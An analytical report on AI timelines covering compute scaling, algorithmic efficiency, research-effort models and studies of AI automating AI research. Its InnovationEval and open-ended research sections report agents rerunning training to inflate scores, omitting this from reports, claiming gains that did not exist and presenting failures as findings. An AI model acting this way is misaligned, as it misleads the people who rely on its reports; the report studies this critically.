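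Builders have also worked faster than the estimates allowed for. A gigawatt data centre now takes about two years to build, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the next doubling will take at least 11 months.

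### Growth to 2030 and after

Epoch AI thinks that training compute can keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest run would then use about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times as many as the largest in 2025, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. Developers may run out of public human-written text before then, but they could train on images, video and AI-generated data. Epoch AI found no single obstacle that would clearly stop the trend, and considers investors' willingness to pay the largest uncertainty. Its earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that chip production would allow a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ operations.

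Even this optimistic assessment implies a slowdown soon after 2030. In 2025 the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while they were running. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. By 2030 one run would need 80% of the world's AI chips.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, forecasts a slightly earlier slowdown, beginning after 2028. It estimates that the computing power of the leading training systems rose about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

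The table gives simple scenarios for how much computing power companies would buy in 2045, all starting from $1 trillion of spending in 2026.

| Path | Spending in 2045 | Computing power bought in 2045, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: spending grows 3% a year; chips improve 35% a year until they are 50 times better, then stop | $1.8 trillion | 90 times |
| Middle: spending grows 3% a year; chips improve 35% a year throughout | $1.8 trillion | 500 times |
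| Fast: purchases grow 2.5 times a year until 2030; then spending grows 3% a year and chips improve 49% | $12 trillion | 24,000 times |
| Purchases grow 2.5 times a year throughout | $19 quadrillion | 36 million times |

The last path would require an economy unlike today's. The slow path is probably too pessimistic, because *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis according to which hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. The other two paths differ by a factor of nearly 50, mostly because of the four years to 2030 and the choice between 35% and 49%.

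Erdil assumed that the world's data centres would perform 10²⁶ operations per second in 2045. If chips last five years, that is about twice the computing power on the middle path and a small fraction of that on the fast one. His forecast is therefore reasonable if spending soon levels off, but too low if the boom lasts until 2030. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, the world's chips would match all human brains combined in about 2033 on the fast path and about 2040 on the middle one.

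### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Less computing power would mean smaller training runs and fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model to estimate their combined effect on METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power for research and training also grew exponentially.

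The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, with *C* standing for training compute and *A* for software efficiency:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

In the second, experiment compute *E* determines how fast software efficiency improves:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures the benefit of more experiment compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers because the model assumes that the supply of computing power, not of people or AI workers, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion.

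If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*, then

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

where ε is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates, so within the model ε must have been constant too. Halving *g* therefore halves the growth of time horizon. These are exponential rates, so half of a fourfold annual increase is a twofold one.

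For OpenAI, the paper uses 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so time horizon grows almost as fast as computing power. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the second equation. Halving compute growth then cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference was small because OpenAI's staff had grown much more slowly than its computing power. A rapidly growing supply of AI researchers would change the result far more.

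One test of whether ε is constant used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope in each family. The test used measurements of the Llama models on METR's tasks, made less carefully than METR's usual ones, and time horizons estimated from other benchmarks.

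After allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the large ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it rests on only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. A constant slope would also fit other theories.

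One forecast of the effect of a slowdown uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It assumes growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. With an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

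Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. Letting ε fall as compute grows fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, and it lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. This version is the most favourable to long timelines, but the evidence for it is a slight bend in the results from a small set of models.

Progress since then has not followed the model. In November 2026, METR found that time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, almost twice the earlier rate, and that public models had reached 27 hours, though the growth rate of computing power had not doubled. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results also rose faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year instead of 6. Steady compute growth doesn't explain all of this progress, so better training methods or AI's help with research must have contributed.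 At the new rate, time horizon would reach one month, about 167 working hours, in autumn 2027, earlier than even the paper's forecast without a slowdown.

Less compute could still mean slower progress, as the model predicts. A new method can speed up progress for a while, but laboratories need computing power to find the next one. However, the past two years show that the ratio of time horizon to compute can change.

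### How much slowing a 2045 date needs

Suppose full automation required a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2 doublings. At the present rate of 3.6 months each, they would take 1.9 years and end in late 2028. For them to last until 2045, each doubling would have to take about three years, roughly ten times as long as now.

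The proportional model converts this into computing power. The table assumes that a leading laboratory's computing power now grows fourfold a year and that any change happens at once.

| Growth in the laboratory's computing power | Doubling time of time horizon | Work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as now | 3.6 months | Late 2028 |
| Twofold a year, half the present rate | 7 months | 2030 |
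| 49% a year: constant spending, recent chip progress | 12 months | 2033 |
| 35% a year: constant spending, longer-run chip progress | 17 months | 2035 |
| 15% a year, a tenth of the present rate | 36 months | 2045 |

Even if spending stayed constant, better chips alone would bring a work-year horizon by the mid-2030s rather than 2045. Growth in computing power of 15% a year would require spending to fall, chip progress to slow sharply, or both. Strongly diminishing returns to compute could also delay the horizon until 2045, but the table does not include them.

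A work-year horizon is an illustration, not a proven threshold for full automation. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and a model needs to complete only half the tasks of a given length to reach that time horizon. AI might take over research at a shorter horizon, or still need people at a far longer one. Reaching 100 work-years would take 12.9 doublings, which would happen by late 2030 at the present rate, but not until 2044 with constant spending and 35% chip progress.

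## How fast algorithms improve, and whether progress gets harder

If computing power stopped growing, AI would still improve for a while, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same chips. Threefold or tenfold software gains each year would offset much of a slowdown in computing growth, unless those gains depend on that growth. A 2045 forecast depends on software progress slowing too.

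### Measuring software efficiency

Researchers usually measure "algorithmic progress" by comparing how much training compute models from different years need to reach the same result. Better training data counts as much as better algorithms in this comparison, so the common term is slightly misleading.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about as much training compute. The later model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Based on how scores rose with compute among GPT models, this implies that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of two to five each year.

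One pair of models is weak evidence, so researchers use larger collections. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues divided models into narrow bands of capability. For each band, they found the first model to reach it, collected later models that got there with less compute, and fitted a line if they had at least three. They also measured how much capability rose each year among models trained with about the same compute. Other researchers fit a statistical model of capability, compute and release date to data from all the AI models at once.

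The early estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year came from a statistical model in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Many later estimates are higher. Aaron Scher, who tracked compute at fixed levels of capability in 2025, got a median improvement of 16-fold a year.

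| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | Compute at fixed capability, plus judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Same | Direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model using time horizon | About 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
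| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, covering all stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because there is little data. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and models reach the top of most benchmarks too soon for anyone to measure a long trend. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month, algorithms would become 5¹², or 244 million, times more efficient in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results only by relying on assumptions. Ho's model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

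Some of the measured gain comes from uncounted compute, because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the compute. But most estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which companies train a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks.

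Summaries of the literature therefore differ on how fast algorithms improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain AI, cites estimates from three to 60. A factor of three to ten is a reasonable central range, though the evidence doesn't rule out lower or higher figures.

### Better data, and methods that need scale

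If algorithms had improved tenfold a year over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the total gain would be a millionfold. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Part of this progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 57% a year, well below Ho's figure of threefold a year.

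Small models may be a poor guide to how fast algorithms improve. They have little capacity and benefit from carefully filtered text, whereas large models can learn from messier text. According to Patel and Han, newer training recipes were valuable mainly because they allowed much larger training runs without failures, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale directly. They measured compute-equivalent gain. If an old method uses *C* operations to reach some performance and a new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). An improvement is scale-independent if *f* is the same at every *C*, and scale-dependent if *f* changes as training runs get larger.

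Most of the changes they tested gave small gains that didn't depend on scale. Few halved the compute required on their own, and combining them saved less than multiplying their separate gains would predict. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gave an estimate of about 77 times.

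The other exception was a correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. At the scale of 2023 training runs, the extrapolated gains were 352-fold for the transformer and 3.7-fold for this correction, compared with 3,360-fold for everything studied combined. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In Gundlach's calculation, mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the model for each word, become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, but stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs keeps growing even if nobody invents anything new.

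The experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, but the conclusions concern runs at least 10,000 times larger. The experiments also include no innovations after 2023 and leave out post-training. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in slope by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. That makes the ranking fairly robust, but not the exact multipliers.

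### What slower chips would do to software

If many software gains depend on scale, a forecaster can't multiply separate trends for computing power and algorithms, because slower growth in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and measured software efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes 2.6 years to rise a thousandfold. Now suppose growth in training compute falls to 35% a year, the rate that better chips alone would provide if spending stayed constant. In the table, the scale-dependent share of software progress is assumed to slow in proportion.

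| Share of software progress that came from larger training runs | Growth in software efficiency after the slowdown | Growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times a year | 4.1 times a year | 5 years |
| Half | 1.9 times a year | 2.6 times a year | 7 years |
| All | 1.2 times a year | 1.7 times a year | 14 years |

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supports something like the middle row. Using Gundlach's projections, it estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time would then have been about 13 months instead of seven, and most of that slower progress came from the transformer. Without another invention of similar importance, progress at fixed compute could be much slower still.

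A shortage of training text would have a similar effect. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about researcher Beren Millidge's argument, predicts slower progress than people expect once companies run out of data between 2028 and 2031 and have to build new chip factories.

But recent progress fits this picture poorly. Epoch AI observes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, but no experiment has measured the effect cleanly. In November, Davidson (2026) still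 considered the question open in *Updates from METR report*, but counted METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against strong dependence on scale.

Forethought adds that scale-dependence could favour faster progress later. Larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and there could be more of these to find than at smaller scales. A company that had built very large data centres could then make rapid software progress even if it never built another. So the case for a late date is strongest if growth in computing power slows soon.

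### The research growth equation

Progress could also slow because the easy ideas run out. Removing duplicated text from training data was a cheap improvement, for example, but developers can make it only once. Whitfill and colleagues represented this with an equation in which experiment compute was the only research effort. The general form, which comes from the economics of growth, is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

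- *A* is software efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising at time *t*.
- *R* is research effort, which people, AI systems and experiment compute can all contribute to.
- λ (lambda) is the return to extra effort at any one time. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort adds only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, constant effort keeps efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If it is 1, that percentage rate halves each time efficiency doubles.
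- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β. For this to stay constant, *R*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β. That gives

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *R*

The ratio λ/β is *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort grows exponentially, the cumulative total grows at the same rate as annual effort.) Doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency if *r* is 2 and raises it by 41% if *r* is 0.5. In the simplest models, AI that does its own research could keep accelerating only if *r* is above 1.

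### Estimates of *r*

*r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of efficiency growth. The most important is for the computing power needed to run models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. After allowing for better hardware, the computing power needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Combined, the four estimates gave efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year, so efficiency doubled slightly more than once for each doubling of research labour.

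Tadepalli compares the result with earlier work by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
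| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Efficiency doubling times and growth in research inputs | None given | 1–4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the estimate for chess programs, which Erdil helped produce, has a central value below 1. Most of the other estimates have ranges that extend below 1.

The result depends heavily on which measure of efficiency is used. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, Epoch AI's tenfold gain a year would give an *r* of 2.7, while Forethought's 13-month doubling time at fixed compute would give about 0.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a total gain of 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023 to scale-independent changes. That figure, one of Tadepalli's four inputs, would give 0.1 on its own.

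*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why the published values could be too high. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. The values could also be too low, since most leave out post-training. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result either way. Their estimates for three areas of AI average 1.40 for λ, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is hard to believe and suggests that the data are too noisy to separate λ from β.

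The equation may also fail when progress is fast. Economists have tested it mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and AI software has improved far faster than that. And because computation has physical limits, *r* cannot stay above 1 forever.

The latest evidence is slightly against progress getting harder. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. He now considers the effect of effort on progress "a little bit stronger" than he had thought. The revision is small because he thinks AI's own contribution to research may explain most of the acceleration.

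### If hiring and computing power level off

If efficiency is tripling every year and *r* is 1, research effort also has to triple every year to keep up that pace. With an *r* of 2, effort has to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, and with an *r* of 0.5, by a factor of nine.

Hiring can't supply this for long. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 2.3 times a year. If the leading companies employed 10,000 researchers today and grew at that rate, they would employ about 75 billion by 2045, many times the number of people alive today.

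The next table shows what happens if growth in effort slows at the end of 2026. In this scenario, λ and β are both 1, so *r* is also 1, and efficiency initially triples each year.

| Growth in research effort from 2027 | Growth in software efficiency after ten years | Total gain in efficiency by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | Threefold a year | 1.2 billion times |
| 35% a year | 37% a year | 1,100 times |
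| 10% a year | 16% a year | 60 times |
| None | 10% a year | 22 times |

The scenario in the first row would probably run into physical limits. In the last row, research continues with the same people and chips, but each improvement takes longer than the one before. Reaching 22 times today's efficiency takes 19 years, whereas at the present pace it would take less than three.

These totals depend on β as well as *r*. If β were 0.5 and λ stayed at 1, *r* would be 2, and constant effort would give a gain of about 130-fold by 2045 instead of 22-fold.

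An abrupt halt is unlikely. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. It also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which its growth slows gradually, reaching 25% a year in 2058. On these assumptions, staff and computing power are both still growing in 2045, though more slowly than before 2029.

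The table also leaves out research done by AI. Davidson estimates that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress. If that contribution keeps growing, total research effort can rise even after hiring levels off. The slow rows would then apply only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, held back the AI's work.

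## Which research tasks AI can and cannot yet do

AI does best on tasks with clear instructions and an answer a computer can check, as in much of programming. It does much worse at choosing what to study and judging whether a result is worth anything. By August 2026, Anthropic's models were leading about a quarter of the company's AI R&D work, but people still supervised all of it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

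Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates how much of the company's research its Claude models do, using Epoch AI's scale from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI leads, which means it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None reached level 5, but more than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or higher, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of the work without leading it.

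To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic was relying on its own product to rate that product. The records also leave out unwritten work, such as the conversation in which a team drops a project. Such conversations are close to the work between tasks that Narayanan expects people to keep. The index doesn't measure speed either, though METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast in October as it had historically.

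OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, by phase of research. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of experiments have since grown a great deal. High-level planning was still a minimal share in August. By then the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, compared with less than one before June.

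OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Coding and debugging

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report in their paper on the intelligence explosion that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

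Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported on AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some kinds of code are also much harder for AI than others. OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks on inference code, which runs a model after training, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

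Agents are good at fixing OpenAI's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also declined.

Bugs in the research itself are harder for AI to fix than broken infrastructure. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. One likely reason is that broken infrastructure usually produces an error message, whereas a mistake in an experiment may produce a believable but wrong number.

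### Running experiments and training runs

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Agents probably helped, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

Agents need more help as tasks get longer. Udinmwen reports that by November they could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

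Large training runs need someone to watch for faults and decide how to respond. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks, which makes them useful as a first line of monitoring. But a run can last three months or more, so a company whose agents got about one check in five wrong would still want people on call.

AI can also manage some smaller training runs from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol found the training configurations, selected the chips and ran the training script. Running a training process is a narrower task than inventing one, and OpenAI employee Jason Liu later clarified that there were limits to what Sol had come up with itself.

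### Interpreting results and choosing directions

OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

METR tested this kind of judgement in November by asking models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

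AI does have some research taste, however. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations it predicts better than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. AI may do better here than at other judgments of taste because these predictions can be checked against the results once someone has run the experiment. Companies have years of such results and could train models on them. Nobody has a comparable set of right answers about whether a new test of AI ability is useful.

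People have already stopped doing much of the routine checking of AI's work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further examination, and that about 50 of them go to a person.

### What a 27-hour time horizon leaves out

METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its old tasks, so Kinniment and colleagues measured November's 27-hour time horizon on new, longer ones. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

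Estimates of time horizons this long can be very imprecise. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on which runs it treated as invalid. Discarding those runs removed the data for several long tasks. The remaining data gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR considered none of its figures for the model robust, but it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI R&D.

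METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the people who timed its tasks were skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so a 27-hour task may take an employee much less than 27 hours. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and rarely involve other people. A computer can score success on most of them. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

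Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest a large gap between benchmark tasks and real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with projections of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

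Part of that gap probably comes from the projection. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, but only at a 50% success rate, and a model's time horizon at 80% is always shorter. Researchers also sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses.

The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's. If the time horizon on real work stayed at a tenth of METR's figure while that figure doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag by about a year.

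For full automation to take until 2045, the time horizon on real work must grow more slowly as well as start lower. Going from two and a half hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours requires 9.6 doublings, which would take just under three years at METR's rate. Reaching a work-year only in 2045 would require each doubling to take nearly two years.

Naam argues that growth on real work is slower. From June to October, OpenAI's internal time horizon rose far less than the forecasts implied. The record covers only four months at one company, and as the agents improved, researchers may have given them harder tasks of the same length. It is still better than most evidence for a late date, because it comes from the work that AI would have to take over.

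### Two unpublished papers

Few studies have tested AI on a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, an AI model for tables of data. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the agents' results in detail.

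Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, which had performed best in trial runs. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both papers.

| Authors' rating | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
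| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents failed even though they proposed directions much like those of the original authors. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially. When an idea failed such a test, they dropped it and presented the failure as a substantial finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

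The agents also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of redesigning the work to fix the problems.

Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the failures came from a poor choice of software around the model. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly every failure recurred.

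### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to find a method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

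Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The part of the method that was within the rules achieved 15% when compared at similar running times. The method also seemed to copy earlier ones that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its report.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A company using such systems would have to check every result, which would take up much of the time that automation should save.

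Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had already learned SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. This qualifies the success that Kirgis and colleagues found in engineering, since an agent can have the right idea and write code that runs, yet still not get the method to work well.

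### What so few cases can show

Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail. Agents that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both projects a quarter of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%. InnovationEval covers a single method, so its 15% figure could have been much higher or lower with another method.

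Both tests also set a high bar, because they compared AI with human research that had succeeded, and many human projects fail. In Kirgis's study, the original authors had months to do their work, while the AI had six days. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach. All of these models date from mid-2026 or earlier, except the two with prior knowledge of SDPO.

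Small studies are better at showing how agents fail, because their logs record each decision. Two independent teams found that agents kept pursuing weak approaches and overstated the results. The same faults appeared in models from different companies, which makes it less likely that either team's finding was due to chance.

Blind peer review covers more papers. One of three papers that the system AI Scientist-v2 generated for a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

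### Why the last tasks might take longest

Erdil's argument for a late date draws on Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily do some things that people find hard, such as playing draughts, but had difficulty with the perception and movement of a small child. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people are not very good at it, so computers can outperform them at it more easily.

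Erdil extends this to office work, so he expects computers' advantage over people to keep shrinking as AI takes on more of it. On this view, impressive results in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of how soon AI can do a whole job. People also tend to underestimate what is left to automate, because they describe jobs by the parts they find difficult.

The project tests fit this pattern quite well. Agents wrote complicated software but were poor at judging how long six days was. Job descriptions rarely mention knowing when to give up on something or when a colleague would find a result unconvincing.

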